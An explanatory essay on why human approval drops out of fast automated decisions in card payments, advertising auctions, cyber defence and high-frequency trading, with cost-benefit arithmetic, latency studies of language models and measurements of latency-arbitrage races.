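# When speed removes the human approver: trading, advertising auctions, payment fraud and cyber defence

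## Human approval, delay and the four kinds of time pressure

Some automated decisions take effect before any person has looked at them. High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell securities in far less than a second. Advertisers' computers bid for space on a web page while the page loads. Banks' computers accept or refuse card payments while the customer waits at the till, and security software cuts off computers that an intruder seems to have taken over. Firms could in principle have an employee approve each action first, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that the opportunity would pass before the employee could approve it. This is true in some of these cases and only partly true in others, and it can be hard to tell which, even for an ordinary card payment.

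When a customer taps a card on a shop's terminal, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The request typically reaches the issuer within 300 milliseconds of the tap, according to VentureBeat's *What AI builders can learn from fraud models* (2026), which relays claims by Mastercard's executives. On the way, Mastercard's software adds a fraud-risk score, which takes about 50 milliseconds. The issuer's computer then approves or declines the payment and sends the answer back to the till.

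An employee at the issuer has limited time to review a payment because the network waits only so long for an answer. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (June 2025 edition), if the issuer does not reply in time, the payment goes to a service called Stand-In Processing or to another substitute that the issuer has named. The substitute answers in the issuer's place, and the issuer is liable for everything that Stand-In approves. An employee who paused over a doubtful payment would therefore not stop it, but would leave the decision to another computer at the bank's risk. In most offices, approval is safe in large part because nothing happens until someone answers, whereas here a payment can still go through if the issuer does not reply.

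Before the tap, people set the limits that the computers apply. Afterwards, the shop can cancel the payment by sending a reversal, and the customer can dispute it.

### Three forms of human control

An *approval loop* is an arrangement in which a machine's proposed action waits until a person accepts it. The card payment has none on the bank's side. (The customer's tap is a human decision, of course, but the bank is trying to find out whether the right human made it.)

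*Supervision* means that the machine acts at once while a person watches and can stop it. Fraud staff at an issuer can follow approvals and refusals as they come, block a card, or switch off a rule that is turning away honest customers. Similarly, if fraud appears on a range of card numbers, the Mastercard network may have Stand-In decline some or all requests from that range.

Under *policy-level control*, people set the goals, limits and stopping rules in advance and review results later, without approving single actions. This is common in card payments. Issuers choose how much Mastercard's backup system, Stand-In, may approve on a card in a day, although they may not go below Mastercard's default. Visa's network has a similar backup, which responds in milliseconds using parameters that each issuer sets, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*.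 The chip in the card approves some payments at the terminal, within a preset limit, without contacting the bank's computer before the sale. People also revise these policies often. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes thousands of rules that run in tens of milliseconds, a tool that client firms use to make more than 450 rule changes a week, and controls that let cardholders cap their own spending on categories such as entertainment.

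Removing the approval loop can therefore leave the other two forms in place. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes much the same distinction for computer security. At one level of autonomy, a person approves each action. At another, the machine acts within an "action envelope", a set of permitted and preferably reversible actions that an accountable person has defined in advance, while a supervisor watches and can halt it. In his view, most disputes about human oversight are about which of these levels people have in mind. His second level combines supervision with policy-level control, but the two should be distinguished because they can fail separately. A firm may have sensible limits but nobody watching, or an alert supervisor but no limits.

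Neither supervision nor limits set in advance can fully replace approval. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models* puts Mastercard's volume at 160 billion transactions a year, or about 5,000 a second on average. A supervisor can see patterns in such a stream, such as a jump in refusals at one chain of shops, but will almost never catch a single bad payment. Limits cover only what the people who set them thought of. An approval loop adds a person's judgement of the particular case before the action takes effect. How much is lost by waiting for that judgement depends first of all on how long it takes.

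### How long a person takes

People respond fastest when they react to a signal they already expect. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 New Zealand adults press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 without the delay of the monitor and mouse. The volunteers had practised, knew that the next target would come within two seconds, and had only one button to press, with nothing to read or decide. Noticing the target took about 131 milliseconds, and moving the finger took the rest. A real approval can't be quicker than this, whatever the design of the screen, and the reaction alone would use up most of the 300 milliseconds in which a tap reaches the bank.

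Judgement takes far longer. The best figures, though weak, come from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions and sort the alerts that detection software raises. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of such centres, says there is no standard way to measure an analyst's effort, and that industry figures mostly give elapsed time, which mixes work with waiting. Its own estimate, based on practitioners' experience, is ten minutes for a low-severity alert, with two minutes for initial sorting, five for analysis and three for writing it up. The writing-up could follow the action, so the delay before a decision is nearer seven minutes. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) gives one to five minutes as the typical time available per alert. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports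 10 to 20 minutes for high-severity alerts at a large internet company. That range comes from a study with ten practitioners, and elsewhere the paper gives the same 10 to 20 minutes as the time an automated investigator saves them, so it should be treated as an order of magnitude.

Even so, judgement takes far longer than reaction. One minute is about 260 times the average reaction time in the New Zealand experiment, and 20 minutes is about 5,200 times.

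Approval can also be delayed because the approver is asleep, in a meeting or away for the weekend. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) reports a median wait of 8.8 hours for six decisions (four approvals and two refusals) in a one-person trading experiment with simulated money. The approver may spend very little of such a wait thinking about the decision.

When a firm reports that human approval is too slow, the remedy depends on which of these delays it means. Nothing shortens a person's reaction time much below a fifth of a second. Better tools can shorten judgement. The system that Li and colleagues built finishes an investigation in under four minutes, which leaves the analyst to check a finding instead of assembling one. Having staff on shift round the clock would remove most of the wait for an absent approver, at the cost of extra wages.

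### Four kinds of time pressure

Ghanem proposes measuring urgency by dividing the time in which a decision is still useful by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is below one, a person cannot approve each action in time, so the firm must either let the machine act within limits or not automate the action at all. The ratio is a good first check, but it does not show why the time is short, and the reason determines what could make human approval possible again.

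In a *race*, the first to respond takes the whole prize. No fixed speed is sure to be enough, and any pause for human approval hands the prize to a rival that doesn't pause. The pressure comes entirely from rivals, so if every competitor had to wait the same extra minute, the order of arrival would not change and nobody would lose by waiting. A single firm cannot impose such a delay on its rivals, but an exchange or a regulator might. Races are the main time pressure in high-frequency trading, where firms compete to reach stale quotes before their owners cancel them. A stale quote is a standing offer to trade at a price that new public information has made wrong.

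A *deadline* is a fixed time after which a response is ignored. Unlike in a race, answering early earns nothing, so a machine can use any remaining time to make a better decision, and so could a person if the deadline were long enough. People often set deadlines by rule. Mastercard, for example, counts timeouts among a card issuer's failures. For cash machines and its Maestro debit cards, it may charge a bank whose failure rate stays above two per cent for two months in a row, starting at 15,000 dollars. Deadlines are the main time pressure in real-time advertising auctions, where the auctioneer must pick a winner while the page is loading and discards late bids.

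The third pressure is a *volume* of decisions too large for any staff to review. Even if no single decision is urgent, a backlog grows once cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, and a case that could have waited an hour waits a week. A company can handle some large volumes by hiring enough reviewers. The security centre that Li and colleagues studied had hundreds of high-priority alerts a day left after filtering. At 10 to 20 minutes each, three hundred alerts would take 50 to 100 hours, or roughly six to thirteen people on eight-hour shifts, which a company with billions of users can afford. Card payments are too numerous for this. Even if a reviewer needed only ten seconds for each payment, Mastercard's yearly total would occupy about 220,000 full-time staff, and its peaks of 70,000 payments a second would need 700,000 people working at once.

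High volume can also lead reviewers to keep approving actions without really checking them. Ghanem cites experiments in which both novices and experts grew complacent about automation that was usually right. He predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of actions would catch more errors than requiring approval for every one, but he calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing. If he is right, the number of firms with a person in the loop is a poor measure of how much human judgement goes into decisions.

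In payment fraud, the main obstacle to human approval is the number of payments, though this is less clear-cut than in the other fields. The network's deadline alone would prevent a person from approving any single contactless payment. But a bank can place a hold on a suspicious transfer to allow time for checking, and even without the deadline, there are so many payments that people can review only a very small share of them.

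In cyber defence, the dominant pressure is *an adversary who sets the pace*. The time available for a decision depends on how quickly the intruder chooses to move. Li and colleagues took 596 alerts and reconstructed the attack behind each. Most attacks were over within four hours, though a few lasted as long as a month. A 20-minute review fits into four hours if someone picks up the alert at once, but an approver who takes 8.8 hours to reply would miss most of these attacks. For a typical attack in this sample, then, the wait for an approver is a greater danger than the time the review takes. Typical durations are a limited guide, however, because intruders can adapt. An intruder who learns that a company approves every countermeasure by hand can strike at night, move faster, or set off false alarms to fill the queue. Some attacks leave no time for review at all. One of Ghanem's examples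 is a computer that is already sending data out, which the defender has to cut off before consulting anyone.

### What removes the approver?

The pressures overlap in every sector, so "it was too slow" is a weak explanation on its own. It could mean at least three things. Delay may destroy the value of the decision, so that even a free and tireless reviewer would be useless. Review may be expensive, so that the firm could wait for a person but would rather not pay one. Or nobody may have required a person, so the firm never had to consider whether to use one.

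The card payment fits all three to some degree. A person cannot answer within the network's time limit, though people at the network set that limit. Even with a longer limit, paying people to approve payments would be absurdly expensive. Mastercard's authorisation rules also don't require a person. It is unclear whether there was ever a human approver to remove. According to Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention*, fraud teams wrote rules by hand before today's models, and writing such rules is policy-level control.

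The reason each of these markets lacks a human approver matters for the forecast that competition will push firms from bounded AI services (systems that perform a specified task with limited resources, time and permitted actions) towards autonomous ones. If delay destroys value, a firm that keeps its approvers loses to one that doesn't, and only a change in the rules of the market can protect the approvers. If the obstacle is the cost of review, better tools may make human review affordable again, though competitors will still be tempted to save the money. If the approver is missing only because nobody required one, a requirement might restore the check at little loss.

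## Calculating when a human check is worth its delay

A firm can decide whether to keep an approval loop by comparing what the loop saves with what it costs. The loop saves money when the reviewer catches errors. It costs money because the firm pays the reviewer, and because the action may be worth less by the time the reviewer approves it.

### The break-even test

Suppose that a machine proposes the same kind of action many times a day, such as accepting an order from a customer. The comparison needs six quantities:

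- *p0* is the share of actions that turn out to be errors if the machine acts at once.
- *p1* is the share that turn out to be errors if a person reviews each action first.
- *L* is the average loss from one error.
- *V(t)* is the value of the action, leaving errors aside, if it takes effect at time *t*.
- *d* is the delay that the review adds.
- *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time for one decision.

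If the machine acts at once, the firm can expect to gain V(0) − p0 × L per decision. With a review, it can expect V(d) − p1 × L − c. The review is worth keeping if it leaves the firm with more, which happens when

(p0 − p1) × L > [V(0) − V(d)] + c

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents on average, and the right side is the value lost during the wait plus the reviewer's pay.

The delay d includes any wait for an absent approver, while c covers only the time the approver spends working. p1 includes the reviewer's mistakes, such as refusing actions that should have gone ahead. A firm can estimate both error rates by having people review a random sample of actions and checking later who was right. But no affordable sample will be big enough for very rare and very large losses.

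### How value falls with time

The hardest quantity to pin down is usually V(t), and the four kinds of time pressure give it different shapes.

In a race, the value lasts only until the fastest rival responds, so V(t) is the prize multiplied by the probability that no rival has responded by time t.

With a deadline, V(t) stays level until the deadline and then drops to zero. A ten-minute review loses no value if the deadline is an hour away, but loses all of it if the deadline is five minutes away.

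The value of acting can also fall steadily with delay. If an intruder is copying files at a constant rate, the firm loses about the same number of files each minute. It can then sensibly accept a short delay for a better decision.

Finally, V(t) may be nearly flat. A bank that decides on a mortgage at three o'clock instead of two loses almost nothing, so the check is worthwhile if the reviewer saves more than the reviewer costs. When there are many decisions to review, delay often does little harm until a backlog builds up.

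If an opportunity loses all its value before anyone could finish reviewing it, requiring approval amounts to banning the action. Without such a requirement, the firm should let the machine act if V(0) is greater than p0 × L, which means that acting at once makes money on average, and otherwise leave the opportunity alone.

### Three illustrative cases

The figures in these cases are invented to show how the test works.

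An advertiser's computer bids for a space on a web page that is worth $0.003, and a person would cost $0.20 to review the bid. If the advertiser can lose at most that $0.003, even a perfect reviewer costs about 67 times what the review could save, so the check wouldn't be worthwhile even with a longer deadline for bids. It could be worthwhile if a bad placement did much more damage, for instance by putting a toy company's advertisement beside a violent video. If the reviewer prevented one such placement in every thousand bids, each placement would have to cost the company more than $200 to justify the reviews. Even then, the company would do better to review websites than bids. If an employee is paid $30 for an hour spent listing permitted sites, and the list governs a million bids, the work adds only $0.00003 to the cost of each bid.

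Suppose an online shop receives a $900 order, and a review would cut the risk of fraud from 5% to 1%. The review saves an average of 4% of $900, or $36. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs $5. If the parcel wouldn't leave the warehouse until the evening anyway, the delay costs perhaps $1, for the occasional customer who cancels. The check therefore costs $6 and saves $36. The $1 estimate could be much too low without changing this result. If the shop makes $90 on an honest order, the wait would have to drive away about a third of customers before the check cost more than it saved.

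If a customer asks a bank to transfer $50,000 and a review cuts the risk of fraud from 1% to 0.2%, the review saves an average of $400. An hour of a specialist's time might cost $50, and holding the money for a day at 5% interest costs about $7, so the review is well worth the delay unless the transfer has a deadline. If the money is for a house purchase that falls through at noon, holding it until one o'clock could cost far more than $400, while holding it until eleven would cost almost nothing.

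### Staffing and the slowest step

In the test, c is a fixed price, which assumes the firm can always buy another 30 seconds of a reviewer's time. That assumption fails at high volumes. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a second and each needs 30 seconds of review, the firm needs 30,000 reviewers working at once. Covering nights and weekends with people on 40-hour weeks would take about 126,000. At $30 an hour, each review would still cost only $0.25, so a check that saved $1 per decision would pass the test even though the firm could never staff it.

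With only 15,000 reviewers, a queue builds up, and a decision that arrives an hour after the system starts waits about an hour.

More reviewers would clear the queue but wouldn't shorten the 30 seconds that each decision spends in review. Computer designers know this problem as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the idea that many processors working in parallel would make computers vastly faster. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs were housekeeping that seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, so the whole computer could become at most five to seven times faster. His paper contains no equation, but its argument implies that if a share *s* of the total time cannot be shortened, the whole can become at most 1/s times faster. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) gives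 the example of a program that is half sequential, which extra processors can make at most twice as fast.

Suppose a machine takes a minute to prepare a decision and a person takes another minute to approve it. Cutting the machine's time to one second brings the total from 120 seconds to 61. Cutting it to a millisecond saves less than one more second. The approver is no slower than before but now accounts for nearly all the delay, so each increase in the machine's speed makes removing the approver a more obvious way to save time. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the same arithmetic to a person overseeing a trading algorithm.

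Amdahl's law covers only speed, however. Where a decision's value barely falls with delay, a person can account for 99% of the time it takes and the firm still loses almost nothing.

### Referring only the doubtful cases

Firms can ease the staffing problem, and spare most decisions the delay, by sending a person only the cases where the machine's estimate is uncertain. This reasoning goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft research program. LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment.

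LookOut chose whether to do nothing, ask or act by comparing the expected utility of each. For each option, it weighted the value of the result if the user wanted help, and the value if the user didn't, by the probability of each case. If the only choices are to act or not, acting is better when the probability that the user wants help is above a threshold. That threshold is the harm of acting when help is unwanted, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of acting when help is wanted. Asking is usually worth less than acting when the user wants help, because the question is an interruption, but it does less harm when the user doesn't. The program should therefore do nothing at low probabilities, ask at intermediate ones and act at high ones.

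The same method works for the $900 order. Suppose the shop gains $90 from an honest order and loses $900 on a fraudulent one. Without a reviewer, it should accept any order whose fraud risk is below about 9%. Now suppose a reviewer costs $6 per order reviewed in wages and delay, catches four frauds out of five and never turns away an honest customer. The shop should then accept orders at once if their risk is below about 0.8%, refuse those above about 31%, and send the rest to the reviewer.

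Referring only the riskiest orders to a human reviewer can be worth more than checking every order. Suppose 900 of the shop's orders each carry a 0.5% risk of fraud and 100 carry a 15% risk. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $6,000 and prevents about $14,000 of losses. Reviewing only the risky 100 costs $600 and prevents $10,800, which leaves the shop about $2,200 better off than reviewing them all.

Horvitz also noted that failing to help does more harm when a user is in a hurry, so the program should act at a lower probability threshold. But he found that users wanted time to read a message before the program stepped in, and more time for longer messages, so in that setting V(t) rose before it fell. If a user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew and did nothing. Doing nothing was safe there, unlike leaving a card payment unanswered.

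The weak point of selective referral is the software's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If a wrong decision gets a high confidence score, the case never reaches a person, and fraudsters work hard to cause such errors by making their orders look ordinary. A firm can guard against this by also reviewing a small random sample of the high-confidence cases.

### Language models under time pressure

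Automated decisions involve a similar trade-off between speed and quality. Larger language models tend to make better decisions than smaller ones but take longer to answer. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how this trade-off affects performance in a trading simulation called HFTBench and in the fighting game Street Fighter.

HFTBench replays second-by-second prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. Each model starts with $10,000 and can trade when the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%. The simulated exchange ranks the models by response time and gives faster ones better prices. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and sped them up by storing their numbers with fewer bits, though using too few bits makes a model less accurate.

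| Model size and precision | Response time | Yield for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit with a fifth of layers at 4-bit | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit with two-fifths of layers at 4-bit | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 7 billion, 16-bit | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.9% |

Compressing the large model made it faster, which helped until the compression degraded its decisions too much. The smaller model was faster in every version but always lost money. The 26.52% figure is the daily yield, although the paper's abstract describes it as a boost to that yield. The gain over the plain 8-bit model was 3.4 percentage points.

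In Street Fighter, the best performer was a 3-billion-parameter model that answered in 195 milliseconds, and the 14-billion-parameter model that had won at trading came last. An even smaller model answered in 142 milliseconds but did worse than the 3-billion-parameter model, partly because the game accepts only about five actions a second, so the extra speed gave it no advantage.

The HFTBench results depend heavily on Kang and colleagues' assumption that the price advantage shrinks in a straight line as response time grows. Under that assumption, a model that is a tenth of a second slower gets a slightly worse price, whereas in a real race it would get nothing. They note in their appendix that other traders close such gaps within milliseconds, so a model that takes 713 milliseconds would arrive far too late. The 26% yield in a day is also a sign that the simulated market is much easier to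 profit from than a real one. Because the results assume a steady decline and cover only two stocks on one day, they are weak evidence about high-frequency trading as firms practise it.

The experiment's figures give a rough idea of how a human reviewer would fare, though it did not include one. The 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the large model probably decide about equally well, and between them every 100 milliseconds saved added about 1.2 percentage points to the yield. If the yield kept falling at that rate as the delay grew, the whole profit would be gone in just under three seconds, before most people could read the proposed trade.

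Most tests of language models that act in an environment leave out the effect of delay. According to *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), they mostly use worlds that stay the same during the task or pause while the model reasons. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models in six video games, both with the games pausing while the models reasoned and with the games running continuously. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a much faster model called Jev in five of the six games when they paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 against Jev's 13.51. An estimate of p1 from reviewers working without a time limit could mislead a firm in the same way, because the facts behind a real approval may change before it takes effect.

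Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake and found that practice under time pressure helped. Versions trained in games that waited for them lost at least 97% of their reward when the pressure was high. A version trained under a clock, which also saw the game change while it was reasoning, lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones.

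Pan and colleagues tried a different remedy that closely resembles policy-level control. Between games, the slow model studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions, which Jev followed with no further help. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. That is still low, but the gain came from judgement that would have been nearly worthless if Jev had had to wait for it during play.

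### Losses that the test leaves out

The break-even test compares averages, which can hide the difference between many small accidents and one disaster. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions a day, each with a one in 10,000 chance of an error that costs $100. If the errors are independent, the firm loses about $100 a day and hardly ever more than $500. If instead a fault made every decision wrong on one day in 10,000, the average loss would be the same, but the firm would lose nothing for years and then $1 million in a day. In both cases, any reviewer who costs more than a cent per decision fails the test. A firm with $500,000 in reserve would survive the independent errors, but the repeated error would bankrupt it. The trading firm Knight Capital suffered a fault of this second kind.

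Supervision suits repeated faults better than approval does. If the wrong decisions are spread evenly over ten hours, a supervisor who stops the machine after six minutes prevents 99% of the loss. Averaged over 10,000 days, that saving is worth $99 a day, which is less than the supervisor's wages. The firm might still pay for a supervisor as insurance against ruin, or it might set an automatic limit on losses, which costs very little to run.

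A firm that applies the test will also count only its own losses. If the customer's bank had to bear $800 of any fraud on the same $900 order, the review would save the shop only $4 and cost it $6. The shop would drop the review, even though it prevents $36 of losses in all. A regulator or card network could restore the check by making the shop bear more of the loss.

When firms race each other, one firm's loss from waiting is also larger than the loss to all the firms together. If a trader misses a $100 profit while waiting for approval, a rival usually makes it instead, so traders as a group lose little.

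## High-frequency trading: the race for stale quotes and the proposals to end it

The races in high-frequency trading come from the way exchanges store and process orders.

### How an exchange handles orders

For each stock, an exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Each offer, called a limit order, states a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. Suppose firm A offers to sell 500 shares at £10.01, firm B offers 300 at the same price a second later, and the best standing offer to buy is at £9.99. To get 600 shares immediately, an investor sends an order to buy at £10.01. The exchange gives the investor all 500 of A's shares and then 100 of B's, because it ranks offers by price and breaks ties by time of arrival.

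The gap between £9.99 and £10.01 is the *spread*. Firms called market makers keep offers on both sides and hope to earn the spread by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. Economists say that market makers provide *liquidity*, the ability to trade at once, and that investors who trade against their offers take it. An investor pays roughly half the spread, here a penny, to trade without waiting.

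Traders send orders and cancellations to an exchange as electronic messages. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes how a modern exchange handles them. Computers called gateways check each message, a sequencer puts all the messages about one share into a single line, and a matching engine processes them one at a time. If a million messages about a share arrived at the same instant, the exchange would still put them in order. Trading floors also gave priority to whoever came first, but computers can detect a gap of a thousandth of a second, which is too short for people to notice between two shouts.

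### A single race

Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago, while a fund that holds the shares in the index trades on exchanges near New York. Suppose a large purchase pushes up the futures price, which implies that a share of the fund is now worth $500.10. If a market maker near New York is still offering it at $500.02, that offer is a stale quote.

Several firms receive the Chicago price at almost the same moment over microwave links, which are faster than ordinary cables. Their computers sit beside the exchange's, and each firm sends an order to buy at $500.02. Most use an *immediate-or-cancel* order, which expires if it cannot trade at once. The market maker's computer has also received the price and sends a cancellation.

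The exchange processes all these messages in the order they arrive. If the first is a buy order large enough to exhaust the offer, its sender gains 8 cents a share, the other buyers' orders expire, and the market maker's cancellation comes too late. If the cancellation is first, all the buy orders expire unfilled.

Profiting in this way is called *latency arbitrage*, or sniping. None of the firms had secret information or had to form a view about the 500 companies. The same move in Chicago sets off races in other index funds and in foreign index futures. A single share can also start a race, because American shares trade on many exchanges and a price change on one can make the quotes on the others stale.

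### Why public news is worth a prize

Economists had long known that a trader with private information can profit at a market maker's expense. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued that traders can also profit from news everyone sees at the same time, because an exchange's matching engine has to put one firm first even if all the firms have identical equipment and respond at the same instant.

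In their model, several equally fast firms compete, and luck decides each race. One of them posts the quotes and the others try to snipe them. Aquilina and colleagues use a later version, by Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), which also allows for private information. If *h* is half the spread, competition pushes *h* to the level at which

investor trades × h = (public jumps + private jumps) × L(h)

The left side is what investors pay the market maker in a given period. The right side contains the number of jumps in the share's value that follow public news, the number that follow private information, and the average loss *L(h)* when someone trades against a stale quote.

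In an invented example, investors make 90 one-share trades an hour. The share's value jumps by 10 cents ten times an hour, five times on public news and five on information that only one trader has. The condition holds when h is 1 cent. The market maker then takes in 90 cents an hour from investors, and would lose 9 cents on each of the ten jumps if it never cancelled its quote in time.

If five firms race, each expects to win one of the five public jumps an hour. When the market maker wins, it cancels its quote and avoids a 9-cent loss, so it loses 81 cents an hour and makes a profit of 9 cents. Each of the four snipers also wins one race an hour on average and makes 9 cents, so no firm would gain by changing roles.

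A market maker too slow to win any races would lose the full 90 cents and only break even, and a slow sniper would earn nothing. Speed is therefore worth 9 cents an hour to each firm that has it, and more firms will buy it as long as it costs less than that. A sixth fast firm would reduce each firm's winnings to 7.5 cents but leave the total prize at 45 cents, because the prize depends on the news and the spread, not the number of firms racing. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe profits in real markets as similarly constant despite the arms race. If one firm then buys faster equipment, the others must match it or stop winning. Once they have all matched it, each firm wins as much as before but has higher costs. A firm that made its orders wait for a human approver would be in the slow market maker's position.

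Investors ultimately pay for the race. If public news no longer caused losses, the condition would hold at a half-spread of about 0.53 cents instead of 1 cent. Sniping therefore nearly doubles the cost of trading in the example, but only because public news is so frequent in it.

### What failed messages reveal

For years nobody knew how much these races cost in total. Budish and colleagues had estimated that the race between S&P 500 futures and the matching fund was worth about $75 million a year, but that was only one of many such trades. Ordinary market data could not show the total because they record only the messages that change the order book. They omit the failed attempts of snipers who arrive too late, so a race looks like an ordinary trade.

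Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina and colleagues studied about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest British companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The messages include the exchange's replies, so failed purchases and late cancellations are visible. A single clock stamped each message when it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network and left the trader's control.

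Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book. At least one had to be trying to trade, and some had to succeed and others fail. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The limit was usually about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

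The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two that could have formed a race would have arrived within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day. The first successful message most often beat the first failed one by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because a later one went through a gateway that happened to be quicker.

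About 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume took place in these races. The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner lost money if the position was valued a second later.

Six firms won 82% of the races and sent the first failed message in about 85%, so the same few firms usually both won and lost. Four of the six mainly sniped, taking about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided. The other two both took and provided a good deal of liquidity. Participants outside the top six won about a fifth of the races but provided 58% of the value of the quotes taken in them.

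Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races, which is about £53 on every £1 million. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. This estimate relies on the model's assumption that competition would make market makers pass on the whole saving to investors.

The results depend heavily on how far apart two messages can be and still count as racing:

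| Longest gap allowed | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of all volume in races | Cost in basis points of all volume | Estimated saving in the cost of liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method (usually about 200) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A longer window catches slower competitors, but also admits messages that may be responses to the first trade or to later news.

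Aquilina and colleagues estimated a worldwide figure of $4.8 billion a year by multiplying 0.42 basis points by the value of share trading on the world's exchanges in 2018. The lowest and highest figures in the table give $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The calculation assumes that London's rate in nine weeks of 2015 holds everywhere. The estimate could be too low, because it leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and private trading venues, and because American shares trade on more exchanges than British ones. It could also be too high, because some exchanges include their opening and closing auctions in the volumes they report. The commonly quoted figure of $5 billion is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

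### The margin and the human reaction

The volunteers in Woods and colleagues' experiment took an average of 231 milliseconds to press a button, between 23,000 and 46,000 times the usual winning margin in London. In an average FTSE 100 share, all 537 of a day's races lasted 43 milliseconds in total, less than a fifth of the volunteers' average reaction time.

Delay makes a human check impossible in these races, since the chance that no rival has responded is close to zero after a single millisecond, let alone a minute. Wages alone would not rule it out. If a reviewer costs £20 an hour, a one-minute check costs 33 pence, a sixth of the average prize. Checking the 71,000 races a day across the 350 companies would occupy about 150 people, and the exchange's largest trading firms could afford to hire them.

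High-frequency trading also differs from card payments in that computers took over work people used to do. Until the 1990s and early 2000s, traders on exchange floors and at desks acted as go-betweens in most transactions.

### Faster since 2015

Newer measurements suggest that the fastest firms have become quicker, but they are less informative about the number of races. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) estimates that high-frequency systems make decisions in a few microseconds and notes that public data show only the winners of races.

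In London, the fastest trader needed 29 microseconds to respond to a message from the exchange. At Deutsche Börse, the German exchange group, the minimum response time was 2.8 microseconds, according to Digital AI Finance's *Chapter 8*, a digest of the exchange's March 2025 presentation. The comparison is rough because the two exchanges have different data feeds.

Some firms try to save time by starting to send an order before they have finished processing the data that would justify it. Eurex, Deutsche Börse's derivatives exchange, calls this speculative triggering. If the data don't justify the order, the firm can direct the message to an address where the network discards it, as Eurex's chief operating officer explains in Global Trading's *The need for speed*. Eurex introduced this arrangement in July 2020 to limit the harm from the practice, according to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into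 Trading System Dynamics* (2021). Celent, a consultancy, reports a claim by Mosaic Finance that the fastest reaction times at Eurex fell from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years. Mosaic is in a dispute with Eurex, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) covers more than a year of trading in Nasdaq-100 futures in Chicago. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart, but published the results at most about once every 7.5 microseconds. Maciejewski's own trading software needed about one microsecond to update its copy of the order book. The data contain no failed orders, and he does not try to explain why transactions come so close together, so the study can't show how many of them came from races.

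Cryptocurrency exchanges are slower but seem to be moving in the same direction. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examined traders who exploit price differences with two operations in quick succession. It found that, over time, pairs of operations with a shorter gap between them made up more of the volume, and the profit per pair fell. The paper suggests growing competition as the cause. This only partly fits the model of Budish and colleagues, in which more competition leaves the total prize unchanged. However, the price differences may also have shrunk as the market matured.

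### How slower investors survive

A pension fund does not need to win any of these races. Suppose its managers spend three weeks deciding to buy £10 million of shares. At London's rate, sniping adds about £530 to the cost. The price could easily move by 1% during those three weeks, costing or saving the fund £100,000, so the managers have far more to gain from thinking carefully about the shares than from speed.

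The fund's managers also don't have to place each order themselves. A broker's software can divide the £10 million into hundreds of small orders and choose when to send each one, within limits on price and quantity that the fund sets. This is policy-level control. The managers still approve what the fund buys, and the software makes the decisions that would lose value if delayed.

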